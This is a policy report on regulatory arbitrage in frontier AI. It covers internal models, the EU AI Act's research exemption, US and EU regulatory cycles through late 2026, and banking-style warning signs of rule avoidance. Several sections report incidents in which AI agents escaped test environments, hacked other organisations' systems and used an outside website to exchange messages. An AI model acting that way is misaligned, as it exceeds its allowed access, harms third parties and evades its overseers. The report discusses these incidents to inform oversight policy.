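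The most serious gap is in what regulators know about models that companies keep internal. When a company releases a model, users, journalists and rival companies soon discover what it can do. Outsiders see an internal model only if the company chooses to show it. The federal bill would let officials demand a developer's code and weights, but they would first have to know that the model existed. New York's registration duty will identify the large developers but not the models they are running. California's officials have no independent way to check the quarterly summaries they receive. The European code requires a detailed report on a model only when the developer places it on the market. For an internal model, regulators mainly get a general description of the company's safety process.

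Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in. After their paper appeared, Illinois passed a law that will require independent audits from 2028, which may help.

Their paper is a close reading of legal texts and doesn't identify any company that kept a model internal to avoid a rule. The gaps still matter because regulators would have trouble discovering such a case.

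### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Google disclosed a similar incident in September. These were accidents, not attempts to avoid a law, but they raised the question of whether European law applies to a model that a company is still testing.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or a system enters service. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* argued in August that this exclusion probably covers the OpenAI case, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. The Article 55 duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. Küsters calls this gap structural, because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

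*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), by Herbosch and Hannes Bastians, reaches the opposite conclusion, that OpenAI's incident was reportable but future ones may not be. Herbosch is one of the 60 members of the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents.

The Commission also takes a broad view, telling Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of the main training run until they retire the model. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models before release, which is consistent with that view. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that there was no consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to unreleased models,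 because the Act is product law and depends on concepts such as "placing on the market".

Article 2(8) has its own exception for testing in real-world conditions. That exception fits an escape from a simulated environment poorly, even though the agents reached real systems, because the Act's definition describes a test that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory.

OpenAI's conduct doesn't settle the question either. It told the AI Office about the main incident, and it filed a report on an earlier one in which its agents had used an outside website to exchange messages. The Act requires reports "without undue delay", but a Commission official would not say when that second report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Soares writes that the Commission has admitted OpenAI failed to report a third incident, from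 May. A company may also file a report it doesn't think the law requires, to stay on good terms with its regulator.

The dispute is now part of the first real enforcement of the Act against frontier developers. In October the AI Office sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The office asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of.

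On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. Two days later the Commission had not announced any, and had last said publicly that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, even though the Act exempts research. Under that theory, the Commission could focus on how a company managed risk across its models, without having to show that the particular model was on the market.

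The outcome will affect what developers gain from delaying a release. If the exemption covers everything before launch, a developer could use a powerful model in-house for a year, describe the work as testing, and have very few obligations under EU law. If the Commission's reading prevails, the duties start with training, and delaying the release doesn't postpone them.

### Is internal use caution or avoidance?

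Developers sometimes withhold a model for good reasons unrelated to regulation. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to produce disinformation. It released the full version that November. No AI safety law applied to GPT-2 at the time.

OpenAI gave a similar reason in July 2025, when it postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish. Sam Altman said the company could not take the weights back once they were out, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). The model came out less than a month later. Anthropic's decision to limit the less guarded Mythos 5 to selected partners also looks like caution.

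The costs support this explanation too. A developer that keeps a model in-house avoids a transparency report in California but gives up sales that could be worth billions. In the condition for when moving is profitable, the lost profit M would far exceed the saving s. A developer that holds back a finished model is more likely to be worried about misuse, short of chips to serve customers, or trying to keep an advantage over its rivals.

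Keeping a model in-house stops outsiders from misusing it but doesn't remove the risks inside the company. The agents that reached other organisations' systems in 2026 did so from internal tests. A developer with excellent motives can still be running its most capable model where regulators know least about it. Its motives would show mainly in how much it was willing to tell them.

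## How do governments react, and have AI rules already moved in cycles?

A government that sees a company avoiding its rules, or fears that one will, can respond in four ways. It can extend the law's reach, as the US government did in November 2026 when it applied its chip controls to rented computing power. It can block the company's exit, as the Chinese government did when it ordered Meta and Manus to undo their deal. It can loosen the rules so companies have less reason to avoid them. Or it can agree on common rules with other governments so a company gains nothing by moving.

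Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, two legal scholars and a computer scientist, describe regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or try to avoid the rules. If they try to avoid them, the government either steps up enforcement or tolerates the avoidance. Companies that find the result too costly can leave the market.

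When many countries regulate at once, governments face a tradeoff between arbitrage and fragmentation, according to *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), the journal article the model comes from. If governments tolerate each other's differences, companies can operate under the lightest rules. If each government enforces its own rules across borders, companies have to build a separate product for each market or leave some markets, and lose the savings of selling one product everywhere.

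Extending the law works best for a government with a large market. Suppose complying with a rule costs a developer $200 million a year, and the developer earns $5 billion a year in the EU and $100 million in a small country (invented figures). It will comply in the EU and leave the small country. A government can also extend its law if it controls something the developer needs, as the United States does with chips.

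A government needs similar control to stop a company from leaving, and must also believe the company is a national asset, so this is mainly an option for the United States and China. Governments are more likely to loosen rules when their market is small, the industry is well organised and the harm would fall mostly on foreigners. Governments are most likely to adopt common rules when they want roughly the same thing and differences between their rules are expensive for companies. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of merger control, where a single country could block a worldwide merger, so authorities made their procedures more alike.

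A 2025 forecast based on a stylised model and historical examples predicted "strategic fragmentation" for AI, in which governments act independently on matters such as computing power and training data but cooperate where it benefits them.

### Race to the bottom or Brussels effect?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of European standards without a treaty. A company that needs the EU market and finds it expensive to make two versions of a product applies the European rule everywhere. Lancieri and colleagues cite Apple, which switched its phones to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them.

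AI developers can easily switch off a product feature in Europe, and several have. Training a separate model for each region is much harder, so a developer trains one for the whole world. Testing that model for dangerous capabilities or better protecting its weights covers American users as well as European ones. EU rules about the model itself should therefore have more effect outside Europe than rules about what a product may do. Five large American companies signed the EU's code of practice, which fits this reasoning. But OpenAI and Anthropic had published safety frameworks in 2023, before the AI Act became law, so it is hard to say how much the EU changed their conduct.

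The better example of strict rules spreading is inside the United States. New York and Illinois adopted California's thresholds, and a federal draft bill from June 2026 borrowed many of the three states' provisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The political scientist David Vogel named this pattern the "California effect" in the 1990s, after the state's car emission standards. Here other legislatures copied the law, which is different from companies choosing to apply it everywhere.

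There is also evidence for a race to the bottom. In January 2025 President Trump dropped the previous administration's AI safety policy, which Lancieri and colleagues read as a possible invitation for companies to shift operations to the United States. Most frontier developers were already there, so there were few left to attract. EU privacy law puts a company mainly under the regulator of the country where it has its European headquarters, which for many American technology companies is Ireland. Lancieri and colleagues say the industry captured the Irish regulator. That overstates the case, since the regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, but other European authorities had to push it into some of its toughest decisions.

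Competition between governments seems to weaken frontier AI laws mostly before they pass. California's SB 53 is much lighter than the bill Governor Newsom vetoed a year earlier, and New York's governor insisted on heavy amendments that brought the RAISE Act close to SB 53. No legislature has repealed a frontier AI law once it was in force, though the oldest is less than a year old.

### Does deregulation help a country compete?

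In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the idea that a country must give up safety oversight to win an AI race. Abiri calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it assumes that a lead in AI lasts, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

Abiri counters the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. A country that permanently gave up safeguards would gain an advantage that soon disappears. This argument was more persuasive in 2025 than it is now, because AI does a growing share of AI research, so a lead of a few months could help a developer build the next model sooner and lengthen the lead.

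On the second assumption, Abiri relies largely on research into environmental rules, including a 2017 review that found their effects on competitiveness were generally small. That evidence is useful for factories but may not apply to AI developers, who may lose their market if a rival launches six weeks earlier. The third rebuttal is the strongest. If deregulated developers make it easier to build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, the country that deregulated is exposed along with everyone else. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as the one between two bank regulators, except that a government can also be harmed by its own industry's accidents.

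Supporters of light rules also argue that slow approval can harm security, because companies that defend hospitals and banks against hackers need the best models early to avoid having weaker tools than the attackers. Even voluntary reviews take time. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, supported a plan for the government to see new models before release, but conceded that a 90-day window was "a real cost in a fast-moving race". They also doubted that the federal testing centre had enough staff to carry out the plan, since developers had recently released six models in three months.

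The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that favours light regulation, welcomed the voluntary approach. But one of its scholars warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that classified tests could become a gatekeeping system that protects established companies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, would rather rely on product liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Lawsuits adjust to new technology without a regulator having to predict it, but they come after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that costs more than its assets. The EU is using both regulation and liability, with the AI Act and, from 9 December 2026, strict liability for software.

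### From licensing to lawsuits against states, 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Nine days later Reuters reported him saying that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, and within about a day he said it had no plans to leave. His support for licensing and his warning about the EU may be compatible, since a company can want a licence system it helps to design but dislike one that others are drafting.

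President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests, but it did not require them to get a licence. California's legislature then passed SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. One of his objections was that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings (Office of the Governor of California, 2024).

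Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025 and issued his own three days later. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. On 22 May the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters said the country needed the ban to beat China. The Senate removed it from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1.

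California went the other way and passed SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. After the veto, he had asked a group of experts for advice, and the bill followed their "trust but verify" approach, according to Anthropic (2025), which endorsed it. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, argued that companies complying with looser federal or international guidelines should be exempt from California's, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. This exemption would have been a permitted form of regulatory arbitrage, letting companies choose their regulator as American banks do.

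On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, found it nearly identical to a draft leaked in November. The draft created a task force solely to challenge such laws in court. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* points out that one of the draft's legal theories closely resembled an idea that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had published in September.

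The Justice Department soon joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The case concerned a law on algorithmic discrimination, not frontier safety. In April 2026 a magistrate judge put enforcement on hold, and on 14 May the governor signed a much narrower version (law firm Faegre Drinker, 2026), so xAI got a lighter rule without moving any of its operations.

### Mythos and the return of federal control

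In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security holes in software that the Trump administration changed its position within weeks and began to consider reviewing models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Mythos, and *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates it to the announcement.

The White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on 21 May, then cancelled about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already in the air. Sacks had called the president that morning and, Frazier and Rozenshtein report, passed on industry worries that a voluntary review could turn into licensing and give China the lead. Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead.

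He signed a revised version on 2 June. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it went to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register, states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence.

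Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two best models. An official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" about security weaknesses had prompted the controls (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6, limiting access to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI received approval for a broad launch on about 8 July.

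Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system in both *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, and the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Companies now have good reason to wait for approval, even though no statute requires it. Conner also objects to the administration's secrecy. It reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it.

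Critics on the right agree with this description. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026), published by AEI, calls it "an ad hoc licensing regime", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) uses almost the same words as Conner. The evidence is only two cases, but nobody has reported a frontier developer refusing such a request since June. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation told Politico this improvised oversight was worse than anything Biden had proposed.

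Congress has been slower. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would set federal rules and suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act. Neither had become law by early December.

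### Developers ask for stronger rules

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident triggered none of the disclosure rules in California's SB 53, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The change would require developers to watch for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

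Some saw self-interest in OpenAI's request for more regulation. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Fortune that costly monitoring could become a "moat" around established developers (*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A year earlier, OpenAI had told Newsom that early-stage teams often couldn't absorb compliance costs that large firms could. But SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so they would protect established developers in this way only if they were later extended to smaller firms.

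OpenAI went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) and asked Congress for mandatory national rules. Until Congress passes them, OpenAI wants states to converge on common safeguards that Congress can later adopt, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". It also endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support. Ramos reports that Newsom signed two of them that month, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on AI auditors.

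Anthropic's requests are harder to reconcile with each other. On 15 October it wrote to Newsom, who was looking for ways to strengthen California's laws. According to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky models* (Stanciuc, 2026), it proposed letting the state's attorney general ask a court to stop a dangerous model from being released, used internally or developed further. It also proposed that developers pay for outside auditors through a state fund, so that no auditor depended on the company it was checking. OpenAI's letter five days later supported auditors and shutdown controls but not court orders.

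On 16 October, the day after Anthropic wrote to Newsom, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only if it persuaded a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. No other agency or official could suspend a model. Developers could pay their evaluators directly, and the bill would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

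*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. The second point is right, because in June the government had needed only a letter, but a court hearing would also prevent the kind of unreviewed order that Conner objects to. Bullock's more damaging criticism is that evaluators would need no licence, so they could compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. Rosen and Rezende disagreed about whether banks chose their supervisors for leniency, but bank supervisors at least aren't trying to make a profit.

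Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft put existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it would settle for. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the section on state laws.

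### Europe delays one set of duties and enforces another

Within a week in 2026, the EU delayed some of its AI rules and became able to enforce others. An amendment to the AI Act took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job or loan applications, The National Law Review reported that month. Most of those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as scheduled.

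The delay mainly helps companies that build or use AI for hiring, lending and similar decisions. Frontier developers got no comparable relief for their models. The Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and European business leaders had campaigned for a pause on competitiveness grounds. No company had to relocate to get the delay, but Meta, Apple and others had already held products back from Europe, mostly over other laws, and this may have helped the campaign.

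### Is this a reaction cycle?

In Kane's theory, firms find ways around a rule and regulators respond with a new one. American AI policy has changed direction at least as fast as banking policy ever did, but avoidance caused few of those changes.

| Change | Direction | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting order, October 2023 | Tighter | Rapid progress in AI after ChatGPT |
| SB 1047 veto, September 2024 | Looser | Lobbying, including warnings that companies would leave |
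| Trump revokes Biden's order, January 2025 | Looser | Election |
| House vote to ban state AI laws, May 2025 (not enacted) | Looser | Rivalry with China and lobbying |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Tighter | State politics after the veto |
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Looser | Lobbying and federal politics |
| Pre-release access and export order, June 2026 | Tighter | Mythos and fear of cyberattacks |
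| California's laws on auditors, September 2026 | Tighter | Earlier proposals, helped by the summer's incidents |
| Controls on rented chips, November 2026 | Tighter | Avoidance of export controls |

These labels are judgements, and several changes had more than one cause. Trump cited rivalry with China as his reason for cancelling the May signing, but that rivalry also makes officials want to know what the strongest American models can do.

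The SB 1047 veto comes closest to a safety rule giving way to the threat of avoidance. Kane also counted lobbying among the ways firms reduce a regulatory burden, so xAI's lawsuit and the warnings about SB 1047 fit his theory even though no company moved. But the record on AI safety contains no example of the theory's central step, in which companies continue the activity outside the rule and regulators have to go after them.

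Coffee's account of reform after a crisis and relapse afterwards fits a little better. The public and politicians paid attention after Mythos and the summer's escapes, and new rules followed. But the order of events is different, because a single election led the federal government to relax its rules in 2025, before any crisis. Biden's order was easy to revoke because it was never a statute, and the voluntary framework is easy to revoke for the same reason. Justin Hendrix's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) treats the June order as further evidence that companies and the public need "a more stable equilibrium", which Kane thought regulation never reaches.

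Export controls on chips, by contrast, have followed Kane's pattern closely. In October 2022 the United States restricted chips above certain speeds, and within weeks Nvidia was offering China the A800, which had slower connections between chips and stayed just inside the limit. The government closed that gap in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025, but agreed a few months later to license it again. Meanwhile, Chinese developers rented chips abroad, until the rule of November 2026. The three rounds of tightening after the original controls came at intervals of 12, 18 and 19 months, so the government has not been getting faster.

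## Which signs would show that an arbitrage cycle is forming?

The US government took a year or more to close each gap in its chip controls, and earlier warnings would have left companies less time to profit from those gaps. Economists have carefully tested two warning signs in banking: firms clustering just below a threshold, and firms reporting less risk than they carry. The evidence for six other signs comes mostly from individual cases.

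### Clustering below a threshold

The Dodd-Frank Act gave American banks a reason to stay below $10 billion in assets. Above that line, the law limits their income from debit card payments, and a bank that stays above it for four quarters in a row must run annual stress tests, according to the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2016). Among banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion, the share of quarterly observations below $10 billion rose from 48 per cent in the five years before the act to 77 per cent in the five years after it, according to the trade magazine MReport. The New York Fed's researchers found no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion.

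*Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) uses the clustering of banks just below regulatory thresholds to estimate what the rules cost them. The more a bank is willing to shrink to stay under a threshold, the more it must expect the rules above it to cost. In 19 years of bank reports, the paper finds clusters below $10 billion and $50 billion in assets, but only after Dodd-Frank, and none below $20 billion or $40 billion, where no rule began. Columbia Business School reports the estimated cost for a bank with $50 billion in assets as 0.52 per cent of average annual profit. For a bank earning $500 million a year, that would be $2.6 million, so clustering can reveal even a fairly modest burden.

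The cluster below $50 billion also shrank after regulators replaced that single threshold in 2019 with four categories that add requirements in smaller steps (Siedlarek and Wang, *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*).

Clustering just below a threshold is good evidence that crossing it is costly, but it doesn't show that the risk has moved elsewhere. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below a threshold increased their lending more slowly, which is not arbitrage in itself. A consultant told MReport that banks might only be delaying the crossing while they prepared for the extra expense. Clustering caused by such a delay would likely be a false alarm.

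The equivalent sign in AI would be a cluster of models trained with just under 10^25 or 10^26 operations, or of developers with just under $500 million in revenue. No one has documented such a cluster, but outside estimates of training computation are too rough to reveal one. The New York Fed's researchers could examine a narrow band around the asset threshold because banks report their assets every quarter. Even if AI developers published exact figures, a model just below a threshold might simply be efficient, like DeepSeek's V3.

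The American rule of November 2026 on rented chips is a better place to look for signs of arbitrage. Its limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and many data centres rent to Chinese customers, so anyone who could see the contracts would notice if the amounts rented clustered around 750. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Some will do so simply to comply with the rule, rather than to avoid its limit. Cloud companies don't publish the size of their leases, so only the US government is in a position to check, and it would have to ask the companies for the figures.

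### Reported risk and actual risk

Under the Basel II agreement, which Germany introduced in 2007, a large bank could use its own model to estimate how likely a borrower was to default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tests whether this led banks to make optimistic estimates.

German supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time. For a few years, therefore, a company could have loans from two banks that both estimated its chance of default in the same year, although only one bank's estimate affected how much capital that bank needed. The estimate that affected capital was typically 22 to 29 per cent lower. If the other bank put the chance of default at 1 per cent, for example, this bank would put it between 0.71 and 0.78 per cent.

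Actual defaults were higher than the models predicted. Behn and colleagues calculated that if the banks had used real default rates, their required capital for these loans would have risen by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent, from roughly €46 billion. The banks seem to have known that the loans were risky, because they charged at least as much interest on them as on comparable loans outside the new system.

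Banks understated default risk on the loans they made in the year after the reform. In 2010, the estimates for these loans fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more than the estimates for loans made the year before the reform. Estimates for existing loans hardly changed when those loans moved into the new system, so an inspector who looked only for suspicious revisions would have missed the problem.

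In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared banks in the United States that had lent to the same borrower as part of the same loan, using data on 14,870 loans and 15 banks from 2010 to 2013. Banks with less capital reported chances of default that were up to one percentage point lower. For a typical loan, that could change risk-weighted assets by 33 per cent, though their slides of the same title put the maximum at 20 per cent. The pattern remained when they allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as a cautious or optimistic culture. It was stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know less.

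Disagreement between risk estimates is suspicious when it grows with the money at stake, but not by itself, because honest analysts often disagree. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compared nine large American banks and found that their estimates for the same loans differed widely, but that only a few banks were consistently high or low.

For AI, this means comparing a developer's assessment of its own model with an independent assessment. The warning sign would be a developer that rates its models as safer than outsiders do, especially where a worse rating would trigger a duty or delay a launch. A regulator could copy the American study by having several evaluators test the same model, and the German one by comparing a developer's results on tests that have legal consequences with its results on tests that don't.

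Nobody outside government can calculate this gap today, because developers' full risk assessments aren't public and no independent body is required to repeat them. The Illinois audits may supply the independent assessments from 2028. Testers can also disagree because one had better tools or more time with the model, so a single gap is weak evidence of arbitrage.

This sign was reliable in banking but slow. The German reform began in 2007, and Plosser and Santos cited a draft of the German study in 2014. The authorities had the loan data all along, so they could have made the comparison much sooner.

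### Growth outside the rule

The banking precedent for this sign is the rapid growth of conduits before the 2007 crisis. The closest AI counterpart so far is rented computing power, which the US government brought under its chip controls in November 2026, so the sign was accurate, at least for export controls.

The amount of rented computing power is much less clear. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting anything from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. Cloud companies don't publish the total, and perhaps don't calculate it.

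One would also expect fast growth in this industry if no one were avoiding rules. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so rented capacity that triples in a year ends up with a slightly smaller share of the total. The sign to watch for is whether the share of computing power outside a rule starts rising soon after the rule appears.

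For safety laws, that share would include models that developers use only internally and large models from companies with less than $500 million in revenue. There is no public count of either.

### Where the chips are

Eurodollars moved to London because American reserve requirements didn't apply there. A similar shift in AI would show up as a growing share of chips in places with weak oversight. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. That leaves about 18 per cent for the rest of the world.

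An earlier count by Epoch AI, for May 2025, put the United States' share at about three-quarters and China's at 15 per cent. The two counts don't establish that China's share has fallen, because their methods differ. The earlier figures came from a list of known chip clusters, which covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in such data as lower bounds.

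Coverage has improved since then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* now uses satellite images and permits to track 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. But satellite images don't show who is renting the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't show this either, because it tracks ownership and most frontier developers don't own the chips they use.

Customs records miss smuggled chips too. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. In December 2026, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman) estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia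 chips had reached China. Smuggling is illegal evasion rather than legal avoidance, but either can make official records of where chips are inaccurate.

Even the host government may not know who is buying advanced chips. Malaysia has 117 approved data centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). On 1 December its trade minister told parliament that officials lacked proper records of the buyers and had asked Washington for their names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

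Bank loans may be an earlier sign than chips, since developers need the money before they can build. In mid-November, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). If lenders start funding similar projects for the same customers in a country that the new rule doesn't single out, the next round of the chip cycle has probably begun. Cheap power and local demand could produce the same pattern, though, so it is important to check who the customers are.

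A developer's location is a poor sign of arbitrage around safety laws, because most of these laws apply based on where a developer sells its products. National totals also can't show moves between states, such as from New York to Texas.

### Moves after bad news, and offers from governments

Countrywide changed its supervisor while the old one was scrutinising it more closely. An AI developer might likewise change its legal home or withdraw a product soon after a regulator finds fault with it. Many such moves would appear in company registers and product announcements. California would also get advance notice if OpenAI's nonprofit agreed to move a headquarters.

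The timing of Manus's move to Singapore and xAI's use of turbines in Mississippi is consistent with an arbitrage cycle, but neither involved a safety rule. The European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic will be a better test. If either company reorganises its European business within a few months of an adverse finding, that could be a sign of arbitrage, although big companies reorganise often and may have planned the change long before.

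A government or regulator can also invite the move. The Office of Thrift Supervision, for example, had a financial reason to welcome Countrywide. Governments publicize their offers to AI developers, so these offers are easy to find. A June 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment describes Gulf states promoting their energy and capital to developers, and Austria has courted Anthropic. Most of this is ordinary investment promotion, but an offer becomes a warning sign when it names a safety duty that the company would no longer have.

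### Longer internal use and new legal structures

One sign would be a growing gap between the first internal use of a model and its release. A frontier model can spend months inside a company before outsiders see it, much as Silverton Bank went too long between full inspections. There are isolated figures for this gap, such as six months for GPT-4, but no consistent series, because developers don't have to publish the date when staff first used a model.

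A longer gap might only mean more safety testing, a shortage of chips or a government review. More seriously, a model that a company never releases has no release date, so the average leaves it out. The most important cases are therefore the most likely to be missing.

Legal structures are easier to observe. An AI developer could use a licence or a new subsidiary to separate itself legally from a model, much as American banks removed guarantees from their foreign swaps dealers so that fewer American rules would apply. Meta's Llama licences, with their European exclusion, are the clearest example on record, and anyone can read them. Rental contracts like the one between Aolani and ByteDance usually stay private. Companies also create subsidiaries for tax, borrowing and joint ventures, so a new one is a sign of arbitrage only if it frees the company from a regulatory duty.

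### Ranking the signs

The table starts with the signs that tend to appear earliest. The order and the reliability ratings are judgements. Except for clustering and underreported risk, they are based on a handful of cases.

| Sign | When it tends to appear | Reliability | Reading in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments advertise lighter treatment | Before any company moves | Low | Many offers, mostly of energy and money |
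| New subsidiaries or licences separate a company from its model | Around the time a rule starts | Medium | Present in Meta's licences; many contracts are private |
| Companies cluster below a threshold | Soon after a rule starts | High in banking, low for AI until developers disclose computation | No cluster on record; not observable with public data |
| Companies move after an adverse finding | Within months of the finding | Medium | Two cases, neither about AI safety |
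| Activity grows just outside a rule | One to three years after the rule | High if measured as a share | Strong for chip controls; no count for safety laws |
| Models stay internal for longer | One to two years after the rule | Low | Not observable; companies need not disclose the dates |
| More computing power sits in places with weak oversight | Two years or more, because building takes time | Medium for chip controls, low for safety laws | 72 per cent in the United States; no reliable trend |
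| Reported risk falls below independently measured risk | Years, or months if regulators test the same models | High | Not observable; no regular independent comparison |

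## Which measures have reduced arbitrage, and would they work for AI?

Bank supervisors and tax authorities have tried many ways to stop firms from escaping rules, with mixed results. Some measures keep the rule in force after a firm moves, which reduces s, the yearly saving in the condition for when moving pays. Others shorten T, the time before regulators catch up.

### Supervising the whole group

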